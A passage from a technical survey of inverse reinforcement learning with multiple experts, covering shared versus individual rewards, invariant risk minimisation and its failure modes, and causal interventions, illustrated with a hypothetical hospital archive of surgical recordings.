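where Zᵢ makes the probabilities for recording *i* add up to 1. It then updates the guesses, counting each recording in proportion to those probabilities:

ρⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢⱼ, and θⱼ = the θ that maximises Σᵢ zᵢⱼ log P(ξᵢ | θ).

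The second update is ordinary IRL with weighted recordings. Suppose the current guesses match the two hernia surgeons, the two groups have equal shares, and a recording covers three repairs by an unnamed surgeon. If all three repairs have a wide margin, the probability that the recording belongs to the cautious group is 69%. If one of the three is close to the vessel, the probability falls to 23%.

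Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried this on a small grid with puddles. They used 5 recordings from a simulated expert that avoided the puddles and 7 from one that ignored them. The algorithm could use up to five groups, and it returned two distinct policies and three copies. It divided ambiguous recordings between groups, which makes sense because an expert that ignores puddles will sometimes avoid them by chance.

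In a driving simulator, one person then played four kinds of driver, including one who hit every car on purpose. To act for a new driver, the algorithm estimated the probability that the driver belonged to each group and used those probabilities to weight an average of the groups' rewards. This earned more reward than learning from the new driver's recording alone or from all the recordings pooled. But the objectives of drivers who seek collisions and drivers who avoid them differ much more than those of two surgeons who both want to protect a vessel.

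Someone also has to choose the number of groups. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) report how this choice affected a recent adversarial method on a simulated hopper with three true modes of behaviour. The method's grouping scored a perfect 1.00 when it was set to find three groups, 0.58 with six and 0.42 with twelve. Choi and Kim let the data determine the number, but Mone and colleagues consider such Bayesian methods too computationally demanding for tasks with continuous movements. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports a similar limit for most methods with multiple reward functions. One application, which grouped students by their learning behaviour, had to describe each situation with 17 discrete features.

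Mone and colleagues propose grouping the recordings by how similar the movements are, then learning a reward for each group. The method does not require the number of groups to be set in advance, and it recovered the true groups perfectly for three of five simulated robots. For a robot arm that reached for six targets, it found twelve groups, because the arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target, so the two groups for each target shared the same objective.

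Mone and colleagues count the finer grouping as an advantage because it lets a user choose the elbow position. For a hospital it would be a drawback, because surgeons who dissect in different orders would receive separate objectives, and so might a single surgeon who works quickly on robust tissue and carefully on fragile tissue. On the arm, the reward learned for one group was on average 0.71 away from the true reward, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Combining the groups' rewards by taking the highest at each point reduced the distance to 0.54, which suggests that the common goal is easier to recover from the groups together than from one alone.

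### A shared reward with individual parts

When experts are split into separate groups, what is learned about one group doesn't inform the others, even where their objectives overlap. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) addressed this by assuming that the rewards of experts on the same task are related to some degree. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) groups experts but also shares information between groups. One neural network computes reward features for all experts, smaller networks turn these features into a reward for each group, and the number of groups grows with the data.

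Chen and colleagues separate the common goal more explicitly. They write the reward behind strategy *i* as

Rᵢ(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + αᵢ R̃ᵢ(s, a),

where R₀ is the task reward that all strategies share, R̃ᵢ is the individual part and αᵢ sets its influence. Each strategy has its own policy πᵢ and its own discriminator Dᵢ based on Rᵢ. Training maximises

Σᵢ [ Eᵢ log Dᵢ + E_πᵢ log(1 − Dᵢ) − αᵢ E‖R̃ᵢ‖ ],

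with Eᵢ for the average over the recordings of strategy *i*. The last term penalises the size of the individual parts. The shared part carries no penalty, so anything that helps to explain every strategy is cheaper to put there.

The main test used two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart with 20 strategies, and moving a one-legged hopper with two, hopping and crawling. The learned task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 for the pole and 0.943 for the hopper. AIRL, which fits a single reward to all the recordings, reached 0.51 and 0.89. For the pole, the individual parts also matched the true preferences better than rewards AIRL learned from each strategy alone, with an average correlation of 0.78 against 0.64, though this gain is only just statistically significant on a one-sided test.

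The design of these experiments favours the method. Chen and colleagues created the strategies by training policies on the true task reward plus a bonus for being different, which is the structure the method assumes. They also labelled each recording given to the learner with its strategy. Experts whose aims conflict in more complicated ways would be a harder test.

In a further experiment, ten people guided a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. The robot learned all three strokes and hit 83% of the balls. The shared reward averaged 1.48 for the recorded returns and 1.28 after the researchers edited the recordings so that the ball missed. This suggests that the reward had captured something about success. But the participants were told which strokes to play, so their recordings can't show whether people with different preferences of their own share a goal.

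### The split between shared and individual reward

Behaviour depends only on the total reward Rᵢ. Adding any function *g* to R₀ and subtracting g/αᵢ from each R̃ᵢ leaves every total unchanged, so no number of recordings can determine how much of a surgeon's reward is shared. For the hernia surgeons, a shared margin weight of 2 with corrections of +1 and −1 predicts the same operations as a shared weight of 0 with individual weights of 3 and 1, which would make the safety margin a purely personal preference.

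The penalty decides between these versions, and different penalties decide differently. With squared corrections, the shared weight is the average, 2. With absolute corrections, counted equally for both surgeons, any shared weight from 1 to 3 gives the same total. (Chen and colleagues' formula, read literally, uses the absolute size, although they describe it as L2 regularisation, which normally means squares.)

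Li and Burdick compared several penalties on simulated path planning, where a single demonstrator has a baseline reward for the terrain and adjusts it for each destination. The Huber loss, which squares small differences and takes the absolute size of large ones, gave the most accurate rewards on average. An entropy-based penalty did very badly. The choice of penalty is therefore an assumption about how experts differ, and a hospital has no true reward to check it against.

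Individual rewards also make changed dynamics less useful, because the reward no longer cancels out of the equations when two surgeons working on different tissue are compared. The hospital would have to record each surgeon under suitably different dynamics to identify that surgeon's total reward up to a constant, and those recordings would still not determine which part of the reward is shared and which is individual.

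### Shared limits and personal weights

Experts may agree about what is forbidden even if they disagree about what is desirable. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that all experts avoid the same set *C* of forbidden situations, while each of K types has its own reward weights. The probability of a trajectory that stays out of *C* is

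P(ξ) = Σₖ ρₖ exp(wₖᵀφ(ξ)) / Z(C, wₖ),

where ρₖ is the share of type *k*, wₖ is its weights and φ(ξ) is the trajectory's features. A trajectory that enters *C* has a probability of zero. The algorithm sorts the recordings into types as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do, then considers adding to *C* the situations that no expert visited. Forbidding such a situation never makes the recordings less probable, because it only removes alternatives. The algorithm therefore adds one only if the improvement exceeds a threshold.

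Shah and colleagues tested this on a small grid where water blocked the way. One simulated expert preferred grass and another preferred rocks, and each supplied 10 trajectories. The average squared error in the recovered constraints was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert. In 50 repetitions with new recordings, the error was 0.023 when the algorithm allowed two types of expert and 0.027 when it had to explain everyone with one set of weights. That difference was smaller than the variation between repetitions, so most of the advantage over the earlier methods must come from something other than modelling the experts' different preferences.

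The algorithm also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because neither expert had entered them. In an archive, a technique that no surgeon used might be dangerous, or just unfashionable or unavailable. The model cannot express a limit that experts usually respect but sometimes cross, such as the safety margin, since both surgeons occasionally work close to the vessel. The algorithm would not forbid working that close and would have to represent the margin through the personal weights. The algorithm is better suited to absolute prohibitions, though K still has to be set in advance.

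### Learning individual rewards from few recordings

Estimating a separate reward for each surgeon takes a lot of data. With 40 repairs, the standard error of the cautious surgeon's margin weight is about 0.74, because this surgeon works close to the vessel in only about two of them. Reducing the error to 0.2 would take about 550 repairs. Pooling 40 repairs from each surgeon reduces the standard error to about 0.3, but the pooled estimate is of an average that matches neither surgeon's weight.

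Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a compromise. They assume that many experts' preferences are different mixtures of a few common components. For expert *i*, the log-odds of action *a* against a fixed reference action are

Θᵢ(s, a) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φⱼ(s, a), with *j* running from 1 to *k*.

The algorithm learns the components φⱼ from all the experts' recordings and each expert's coefficients Wᵢⱼ from that expert's own. It then converts each component into a reward and combines these rewards using the same coefficients. This is an approximation, but it avoids a separate calculation for every expert. The hernia example would need only two components, one for finishing and one for the margin, so a new surgeon would need only two coefficients.

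This also lets the learner fill gaps in one expert's recordings using other experts' recordings. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in situations where an agent was never recorded but other agents were. The 128 simulated agents made 500 decisions each.

| Task | Common components | Separate fit for each agent | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
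| Navigation through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommending content | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Common components did best or tied for best on every task, and simple pooling did poorly. With 10,000 decisions per agent, separate fits did almost as well as common components on the highway task, but not on the others. When Tran and colleagues deleted recordings from the agents that revealed most about one direction of preference, the error in that direction grew more than when they deleted the same number of other recordings. Many cases from a few similar surgeons are therefore a poor substitute for cases from surgeons whose preferences vary.

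All three tasks were synthetic, and the agents' rewards had only four hidden dimensions, so the assumption of a few components fit reasonably well by design. Like Hao and colleagues, Tran and colleagues fix each situation's average reward in advance, here at the same value for every agent. This excludes pairs such as the bleeding-averse and haste-averse surgeons, whose averages in a bleeding field differ. The components, like the split into shared and individual parts, are also not unique. Mixing them together and adjusting the coefficients to compensate leaves every reward unchanged, so a learned component need not correspond to anything a surgeon would recognise.

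### Habits, differences of degree and unusual patients

Both hernia surgeons give the margin a positive weight. The surgeon who started from the left 80% of the time has a weight of +1.39 on that side, while the one who did so 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39. A strict invariance penalty removes both features. A model with squared corrections gives the margin a shared weight of 2 and the left side a shared weight of 0, which seems better in both cases.

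However, this success depends on whose recordings are in the archive. If a third surgeon also started from the left 80% of the time, the shared weight on the left side would rise to 0.46, and a trainee who started from the right would lose marks for departing from a majority habit. Invariance would still remove the side from the score. Invariance is better when experts differ in arbitrary habits, and modelling individual aims is better when they differ in how much they value the same thing. The recordings alone can't show which of these applies, since a minority preference may be important. Someone who knows the operation has to judge whether the feature matters to the patient.

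Whether the hospital needs to separate the shared and individual parts of a surgeon's reward also depends on its purpose. It needs only the total reward to predict how a particular surgeon will operate on new tissue. If it wants to score trainees against a common standard, it needs to separate the parts, and it should choose the penalty openly because the penalty helps to set that standard.

In a model with shared and individual parts, the individual parts also pick up the effects of whatever the recordings omit. If frailty is not recorded, the model would give the day-clinic and emergency surgeons a shared weight of about 0.35 on keyhole surgery and individual corrections of about 0.8 in opposite directions, even though their objectives are the same.

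## When a change of surgeon or patient counts as an intervention

The four views differ first on what counts as an intervention. Ovinnikov and colleagues call any difference between experts an intervention, including in what they want. The theorems of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues apply only when the reward stays fixed while the dynamics or the discounting change. A hospital group that compares two surgeons' archives has to decide which description fits, and the archives don't record what differed.

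Even a change of aims fits the definition of a soft intervention in Ni's *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), because a surgeon who starts to care more about bleeding still responds to the state of the surgical field. The important question is which mechanism the change replaces.

### What can differ between two batches of operations

| What differs | What changes in the model | Does the link from situation and action to the optimality label survive? | What a learner can gain |
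|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Starting states | Yes, if the recording shows everything the objective depends on | Choices in situations that other patients never reached |
| Tissue response | Dynamics, and the policy adapts | Yes, on the same condition | Information about the objective, if the dynamics pass the rank condition |
| Instruments | Dynamics, and sometimes the action itself | Yes, if the recorded actions still mean the same thing | The same as for tissue |
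| What was recorded | Nothing in the operation | Not if the missing information matters to the objective | How much the inferred objective depends on the recording |
| Skill: steadiness of hand | Dynamics, and the policy adapts | Yes | The same as for tissue, if the learner knows each surgeon's own results |
| Skill: consistency of choice | Policy | Only up to scale | Which options a surgeon prefers, but not how strongly |
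| Aims | Reward and policy | No, unless the surgeons differ only in features outside a common core | Each surgeon's own objective |

Skill takes up two rows because it can affect an operation in two ways. The bleeding-averse surgeon chooses quick dissection 27% of the time on fragile tissue and 73% on robust tissue. A much steadier colleague with the same objective might never cause bleeding, even on fragile tissue, and would choose quick dissection 73% of the time there. If the learner bases the dynamics on each surgeon's own results, the colleague's steadiness is as informative as a change of tissue. If it uses the first surgeon's results for both, it will infer that the colleague has a different objective.

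By contrast, a surgeon who chooses less consistently behaves as if every reward had shrunk by the same factor. If the cautious hernia surgeon became half as consistent, the rate of finished repairs would fall from 88% to 73% and the wide-margin rate from 95% to 82%. The bolder surgeon keeps a wide margin 73% of the time but still finishes 88% of repairs, so inconsistency alone cannot explain the difference between them.

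With new instruments, it can be unclear whether two recorded actions are the same action. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show the problem in a stylised model of cholesterol. One kind of cholesterol raises a heart-disease score by 2 per unit and another lowers it by 1, but the researcher records only the total. When the two vary equally and independently, an extra unit of the total goes with an average rise of 0.5 in the score, but adding a unit of the harmful kind raises it by 2. "Quick dissection" may be a similar total, combining faster cutting and harder pulling. Two surgeons who are quick in different ways would then get different results from what the archive treats as one action, even if they agreed about the value of each component.

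Changing what is recorded isn't an intervention on the operation. If the day clinic starts to record frailty, its surgeon's objective stays the same, but the objective a learner infers may change. Comparing the objectives inferred from two recordings of the same operations, one fuller than the other, is therefore a useful test of how much the missing information matters.

### The conditions for invariant prediction

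Peters and colleagues allow interventions that fix a predictor, disturb it with noise, or rearrange which predictors cause which. The target must keep the same direct causes and respond to them in the same way. For data with hidden variables, Peters and colleagues also require that the grouping not depend on the target, on anything the target affects, or on the hidden variables.

IRM's condition is slightly weaker. Under squared error, the best predictor is the average of the target given the features, so Arjovsky and colleagues allow an intervention if it leaves the target's average given its direct causes unchanged, keeps the variance around that average finite, and creates no causal loops. The weaker condition makes no difference for the optimality label, because the label is always 0 or 1 and its average therefore determines its whole distribution.

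In both versions, the condition must not act directly on the target. Peters and colleagues believe that researchers can often verify this, and it was easy in their gene-knockout examples because the experimenters knew which genes they had knocked out. Nobody has a comparable list of what changes when one surgeon replaces another. There is good reason to expect the rule to hold for differences in tissue response and case mix, since neither enters the reward function. It is doubtful when surgeons' aims differ, which is the case Ovinnikov and colleagues concentrate on.

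### Whether a difference in aims passes

If the optimality label O depends on each surgeon's own reward, including personal preferences, then switching between surgeons with different aims changes P(O | s, a). Such a switch does not count as an intervention because it acts directly on the target.

One could instead let the true task reward set the label for everyone. A surgeon's preferences would then affect only the choice of actions, which is an admissible intervention on the policy, but the label might no longer predict the recordings. The day-clinic surgeon starts from the left 80% of the time by preference. If the task reward is the same for either side, a model based on it predicts a left start 50% of the time. Fitting the recordings gives the surgeon's own reward, including preferences, and the learner needs some other way to decide which part is preference.

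Ovinnikov and colleagues defend their approach on the ground that the experts share at least part of their reward. To see what this defence needs, write *k* for the features of a step that belong to the goal and *h* for the rest. Let surgeon *e*'s reward be r*(k) + dₑ(h), where r* is the shared core and dₑ is personal. With all rewards shifted to zero or below, the probability of the label given the core features alone is

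Pₑ(O = 1 | k) = exp(r*(k)) × Eₑ[exp(dₑ(h)) | k],

where Eₑ averages over the personal features of surgeon *e*'s steps. The first factor is the same for every surgeon. The defence works if the second factor doesn't vary with *k*. It may differ between surgeons by a constant multiple, since that only adds a constant to the reward.

Suppose both surgeons give clipping the artery first an advantage of 2.2, so each does it 90% of the time. They prefer opposite starting sides, each by 1.39. An assessor labels a sample of each surgeon's steps by that surgeon's own standard, and a learner then estimates the value of clipping without taking the starting side into account.

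| Sample | Label rate, day clinic (clipped / not clipped) | Label rate, emergency (clipped / not clipped) | Inferred advantage, day clinic | Inferred advantage, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the steps start from the left, clipped or not | 62.5% / 6.9% | 62.5% / 6.9% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 80% of clipped steps start from the left, and 20% of the others | 85.0% / 4.4% | 40.0% / 9.4% | 2.95 | 1.44 |

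In the first sample, the defence succeeds because clipping has the same relation to the label for both surgeons, and the learner can ignore the side. In the second, clipping and the side are correlated, perhaps because the artery is easier to reach from the left. The surgeons still value clipping equally, but clipping's relation to the label is no longer invariant. Adding the side to the predictors wouldn't help, because the side's relation to the label is opposite for the two surgeons.

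The defence therefore requires more than a common goal. Surgeons must give each goal feature the same weight, which excludes the hernia surgeons, who both want a wide margin but to different degrees. The value of a goal feature must not depend on a personal feature. Personal features must also be unrelated to goal features among the steps that the learner compares, and a personal choice early in the operation must not make a goal harder to reach later. Finally, the surgeons must differ in their habits. If they all trained under the same teacher and all start from the left, the learner will treat the starting side as part of the goal.

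The consequences of violating these assumptions depend on the method. Peters and colleagues say that a condition with a direct effect on the target usually reduces their procedure's power without leading it to false conclusions. The true causes no longer give an invariant prediction, so the procedure will tend to reject them along with everything else and report no causes. An invariance penalty lacks this safeguard because it always returns a reward function. For the hernia surgeons, a strict penalty returns one without the safety margin.

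### Nobody measures the optimality label

Peters and colleagues could test for invariance in the knockout data because the experimenters had measured the target gene. In the archive, however, the optimality label equals 1 for every step, so any set of features would pass an invariance test on it.

The variation has to come from steps that the learner generates, so the label separates recorded steps from generated ones. Ovinnikov and colleagues give the discriminator's optimal output as p/(p + q), where *p* is how often the step occurs in the recordings and *q* is how often it occurs in the generated operations. The frequency *p* depends on the case mix and the dynamics as well as on the reward.

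Suppose both surgeons always dissect an inflamed gallbladder carefully. These dissections make up 5% of the steps at the day clinic and 30% in the emergency department, where inflammation is more common. If they make up 15% of the generated steps, the best answer is 25% for the day clinic and 67% for the emergency department. Under the penalty, careful dissection would wrongly count as a personal quirk, as blood loss does under the simpler formula when surgeons have different patients. Generating separate operations for each surgeon's patients would again avoid this mistake.

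A researcher can test this more directly by comparing the surgeons' behaviour in the recordings. The model implies that two surgeons have the same policy in every situation if they share an objective, discount the future alike, face the same dynamics, choose equally consistently and respond only to what is recorded. A difference in policy would refute the combination of assumptions without showing which one was wrong.

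### How patients reach their surgeons

Two archives may differ because of how patients came to be in them. In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) set out what a researcher has to assume before attributing a difference between data sets to the condition. They add the condition, which may be a drug, a laboratory, the time of day or the patient's sex, to the causal model as a variable and analyse all the data together. They observe that interventions are only one kind of change of context. For example, a researcher can compare a drug's effect in men and women without changing anyone's sex.

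Two optional assumptions take the place of randomisation. The first, exogeneity, is that nothing in the system affects the condition. The second is that no hidden variable affects both the condition and the system. Mooij and colleagues consider exogeneity often easy to justify, but one of their counterexamples is that a doctor normally diagnoses a patient before choosing a treatment. The choice of surgeon can also depend on the patient. If a referring doctor sees severe inflammation on a scan and sends the patient to the emergency surgeon, the patient's state has affected the condition, so exogeneity fails. If the doctor also responds to frailty that nobody records, the second assumption fails too.

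A lack of exogeneity is a bigger problem for comparing results than for invariance. If patients are referred based on recorded inflammation, the link to the label doesn't change, so the learner can still compare objectives, but the hospital has to adjust for inflammation before attributing heavier bleeding to the emergency surgeon. If they are referred based on unrecorded frailty, both comparisons become unreliable.

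Allocation that depends on how the operation is going causes a more serious problem. Suppose two surgeons each perform 100 difficult dissections, and 60 of each surgeon's dissections are expert-level. The second surgeon takes over in half of the cases where the first surgeon's dissection has gone badly, and the hospital files each operation under whoever finished it. The first surgeon's file has 60 expert-level dissections out of 80, or 75%, and the second's has 60 out of 120, or 50%. Grouping the operations this way breaks the rule that the grouping may not depend on the target or its effects. Filing each step under the surgeon who performed it would restore the true rate of 60% for both.

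Even random allocation would leave some doubt about what had changed. Mooij and colleagues imagine an experimenter who tosses a coin to decide which plants get sugar dissolved in water, and gives the others nothing. If the treated plants grow faster, someone who recorded only the sugar would credit the sugar, though the water may be responsible. They also warn that in a carefully randomised experiment on cells, a different assistant may handle each batch. A surgeon comes with a team, a set of instruments and often an operating theatre, so randomly allocating patients to surgeons would show the combined effect of all these, not the effect of the surgeon's aims alone.

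### When the claim becomes circular

A researcher also has to say which real change corresponds to which intervention in the model. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this is usually ambiguous. In one of their examples, a variable may record whether cataract surgery took place, but different doctors can perform it at different times, in different places and with slightly different equipment.

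They explain the danger with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and asks which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have also intervened on A. He then finds an action that changes only B, and she says this confirms her prediction. But she would have rejected any action that gave another result. Even if B had in fact caused A, she would have accepted an action that set B to 5 and held A's distribution steady.

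Jørgensen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose an action counts as a particular intervention exactly when its result matches the model's prediction for that intervention. Then every model that fits the data collected without interventions is also correct about interventions, and no experiment can refute it. They also prove that four reasonable requirements together lead to this reading:

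- An action that behaves like an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher has in mind.
- An action doesn't count if it creates dependencies that the causal diagram rules out.

The search for a shared objective can become circular in the same way. Suppose a researcher claims that all the surgeons share an objective and that the differences between them are interventions that leave it unchanged. A new surgeon then turns out to value the safety margin less, so the researcher reclassifies the margin as a personal preference and removes it from the shared objective. If this happens with every new surgeon, no surgeon's behavior can disprove the claim, because "the shared objective" has come to mean whatever the surgeons haven't yet disagreed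 about. Eventually, nothing may be left in it. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a representation that is always zero trivially satisfies their definition of a causal representation, and a reward of zero everywhere would likewise be invariant across all surgeons.

Avoiding this circularity means dropping at least one of the four requirements, and Jørgensen and colleagues consider several ways to do so. In the reading that best fits the surgeon example, an action that changes several mechanisms counts as an intervention on each of them separately, and the model has to predict the result from any one of them alone. The researcher would declare in advance that a change of surgeon is an intervention on the policy. The model then predicts that the same dissection of the same tissue causes bleeding equally often under either surgeon. If one surgeon has a steadier hand, the recordings will contradict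 this prediction, and the researcher will have to add skill to the model.

A stricter reading counts only perfect interventions, in which the new mechanism no longer depends on its former causes. A hospital rule that fixes the instrument for every operation would qualify, but a change of surgeon wouldn't, because any surgeon's choices still depend on the patient. A third reading counts only the simplest way of making a change. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that one might pay people to smoke for a week to find out how it affects the heart, but the result would mislead if the participants also took up exercise to compensate. For the hospital group, the simplest change would be to swap the surgeons and keep the same theatre, team, instruments and patient list. The measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model, and in one example from Jørgensen and colleagues, the same model is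 valid under one measure and false under another.

With any of these readings, a failed prediction may mean that either the model or the reading is wrong. But the readings would prevent the researcher from moving the safety margin out of the shared objective after seeing the results.

### Interventions made on purpose

A learner that makes the change itself avoids much of this trouble. Ovinnikov and colleagues cite de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) on causal confusion in imitation learning. In one of that paper's examples, the learner sees a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the learner may rely on it. But when the learner drives, the light stays off until the learner brakes, so the learner may never start to brake.

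To find out which inputs the expert responds to, the learner first trains policies for the 2ᵐ possible sets of *m* inputs. It then eliminates the wrong sets, either by running the policies in the environment and measuring their reward or by querying the expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. A standard alternative, which queries the expert about situations the learner gets into, needed 20 times as many queries to do as well on one simulated task and 600 times as many on another. The elimination approach did worse when the researchers scrambled the inputs so that causes and distractions were no longer separate. Raw video of an operation would probably present the same difficulty.

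These experiments meet conditions that a change of surgeon may not. The learner decides when to intervene, so nothing about a patient influences the choice. The learner changes only its own policy, not how the environment responds. The target is the expert's action, which anyone can observe. But the experiments reveal what the expert responds to, which is narrower than what the expert wants. The nearest equivalents for learning objectives are the methods of Amin and Singh and of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which choose the dynamics in which the expert performs.

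Deliberate interventions are also risky, because an imperfect policy has to act before anyone can see where it goes wrong. De Haan and colleagues suggest that experts could compare recorded attempts instead of intervening in a dangerous situation. In surgery, those attempts would have to take place in a simulator. Pausing a surgical video and asking surgeons what they would do next is safer still, and it lets the researcher show every surgeon the same patient.

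### Checks on an existing archive

A hospital group that only has recordings can still test some of the assumptions:

1. Before fitting anything, write down which mechanisms a change of surgeon is supposed to replace and which features belong to the goal. Leave one surgeon out of the analysis, then see whether those features have the predicted weight in that surgeon's recordings.
2. Compare how tissue responds to the same action in the same situation under each surgeon. A difference suggests that skill, instruments or missing information vary, and that one set of dynamics won't do for everyone.
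3. Try to predict the surgeon from what doctors knew about the patient before the operation. If the prediction works, allocation wasn't random. Emergency patients who went to whoever was on call may provide a fairer comparison.
4. Where the tissue responds alike, compare the surgeons' choices one feature at a time. If all of one surgeon's preferences are weaker by the same factor, inconsistency is a likely explanation. If only one preference differs, the surgeon's aims or some hidden information are more likely to be responsible.
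5. Divide one surgeon's recordings at random and treat the halves as two surgeons. A method that removes features from the objective in this test is reacting to noise.
6. Ask outside surgeons to mark a sample of steps as expert-level or not, without telling them who operated. This supplies the missing label, and the researcher can test whether its relation to the situation and the action is the same for every surgeon. The marks will reflect the assessors' idea of the goal, so a stable relation would show that one standard fits everyone's work, while the surgeons might still want different things.

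## How many conditions are needed, and how different they must be

Two conditions can identify a reward if their dynamics differ in the right way and the recordings contain everything that matters. Working out which recorded features belong to the objective usually takes more than two. Even if every change of surgeon is a valid intervention, a habit may happen to have the same relation to good work for all three surgeons in the archive. Theorists have studied, mostly for classifiers, how many conditions are needed to rule out such coincidences. Their results matter here because the large-scale method of Ovinnikov and colleagues applies the invariance penalty to a classifier, the discriminator.

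### More habits than surgeons

Suppose outside assessors have marked each step as expert-level or not, and the archive records two habits: how far to the left the surgeon starts and how steeply the surgeon holds the instrument. The table gives the average measurements for expert-level steps. For all other steps the averages have the opposite sign, and every measurement has a variance of 1 around its average.

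| Surgeon | Start to the left | Steepness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day clinic | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Emergency | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third surgeon | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the learner has demonstrations from only the first two surgeons, neither habit looks invariant, because each habit's relation to good work changes sign between them. But the sum of the two habits has the same relation to good work for both surgeons. A classifier that uses only the sum classifies about 76% of each surgeon's steps correctly, and its invariance penalty is zero. Adding the sum to the features that belong to the goal improves the fit, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) will include it no matter how large the penalty strength λ is. For the third surgeon, the classifier that uses only the sum is correct on about 8% of the steps.

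Including the third surgeon's recordings solves the problem, because no weighted sum of the two habits has the same relation to good work for all three surgeons. There is one unknown weight per habit, and the weights must satisfy one equation per surgeon. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives an exact threshold for linear features. With E conditions and dₑ features whose relation to the label varies, IRM recovers the goal features if E > dₑ, except in degenerate cases. If E ≤ dₑ and the conditions' averages are linearly independent, the best solution relies on the varying features.

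Three surgeons are therefore enough for two habits, and ten habits would take eleven. Arjovsky and colleagues originally required more, about 16 conditions for ten habits and two goal features. Splitting the day-clinic surgeon's recordings into two files wouldn't help, because it would only repeat an equation.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, normally distributed features, and goal features with the same distribution in every condition. A change in case mix would violate the last assumption. These assumptions make the threshold exact, but there would still be too few equations without them. A video of an operation contains far more than two incidental features.

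The hospital can reduce the problem by defining its features in advance. In the example, two surgeons are enough for the method of Peters and colleagues to reject both habits, because no set of predefined variables that includes either habit gives an invariant prediction. The sum passes only because IRM can construct it as a new feature.

### Non-linear features

Even a large number of conditions may not be enough when the predictor is a neural network. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the goal features for inputs close to the training conditions and reverts to the ordinary fit everywhere else. With 100 habits, one version differs from the correct predictor on at most about four training examples in a million, so its penalty is close to zero. In a new condition far enough from the training conditions, it behaves almost exactly like the ordinary fit. If the habits'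 relation to good work reverses there, it can be wrong about nearly every step.

Training conditions that covered the whole range of surgeons' habits would prevent this failure, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the ordinary fit would then probably do as well. Their theorem shows that a predictor with this flaw exists, not that training would find it. Even so, a low penalty doesn't prove that a hospital's learned reward will work for a new surgeon, because no realistic number of recordings from the same surgeons would reveal the flaw.

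### A penalty that increases reliance on a habit

The practical version of IRM can also fail even when the conditions are sufficient. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two yes-or-no cues. In the surgical example, clipping the artery first agrees with the assessors' verdict in 90% of cases for both surgeons. Starting from the left agrees with it in 80% of the day-clinic surgeon's cases and 75% of the emergency surgeon's. The learner predicts the verdict on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means expert-level. The table also shows the error for a new surgeon, for whom starting from the left agrees with the verdict in only 10% of cases.

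| Method | Prediction: clips first, starts left | Prediction: clips first, starts right | Error, day clinic | Error, emergency | Error, new surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical penalty, strictly enforced | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Errors are half the average squared difference from the verdict. The paper reports 0.28 for the ordinary fit with the new surgeon, but the predictions it lists give 0.30. Exact IRM correctly ignores the starting side. With the practical penalty, the learner relies on the starting side more than the ordinary fit does, which raises its error with the new surgeon.

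The penalty misses the problem because it tests only whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would reduce the error. When a surgeon clips first and starts from the left, the average verdict is 0.95 at the day clinic and 0.93 in the emergency department, so the prediction of 0.96 is too high for both. When the surgeon clips first but starts from the right, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so the prediction of 0.29 is too low for both. Increasing the multiplier would make the first prediction worse and the second better, and these effects cancel in each condition. Exact IRM would reject this solution because it checks each prediction separately.

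Adding more surgeons of the same kind would not help. Kamath and colleagues prove that the practical method chooses the same predictor no matter how many conditions are added, as long as the starting side agrees with the verdict more than 72% of the time in each. But adding one surgeon whose starting side is unrelated to the verdict would lower the average agreement to 68%, and the method would then choose the correct predictor.

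The failure was milder in experiments. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images of coloured digits with the same structure, the penalised networks did about as well as the ordinary ones. The failure became clearer when the network processed the digit and the colour separately.

Exact IRM needs only two distinct conditions in this example. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two are enough if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the conditions vary smoothly in a technical sense. This is consistent with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues because their learner can choose from infinitely many weighted sums and tailor one to the surgeons in its data.

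However, these results assume that the learner knows the exact probabilities. In a similar example with three conditions, changing the probabilities by at most half a percentage point made the strictly enforced penalty return a predictor that ignores its inputs. Estimated probabilities would typically be off by that much even with 7,500 recorded steps per surgeon. A softer penalty tolerates such errors, but someone has to choose its strength.

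### Repairs

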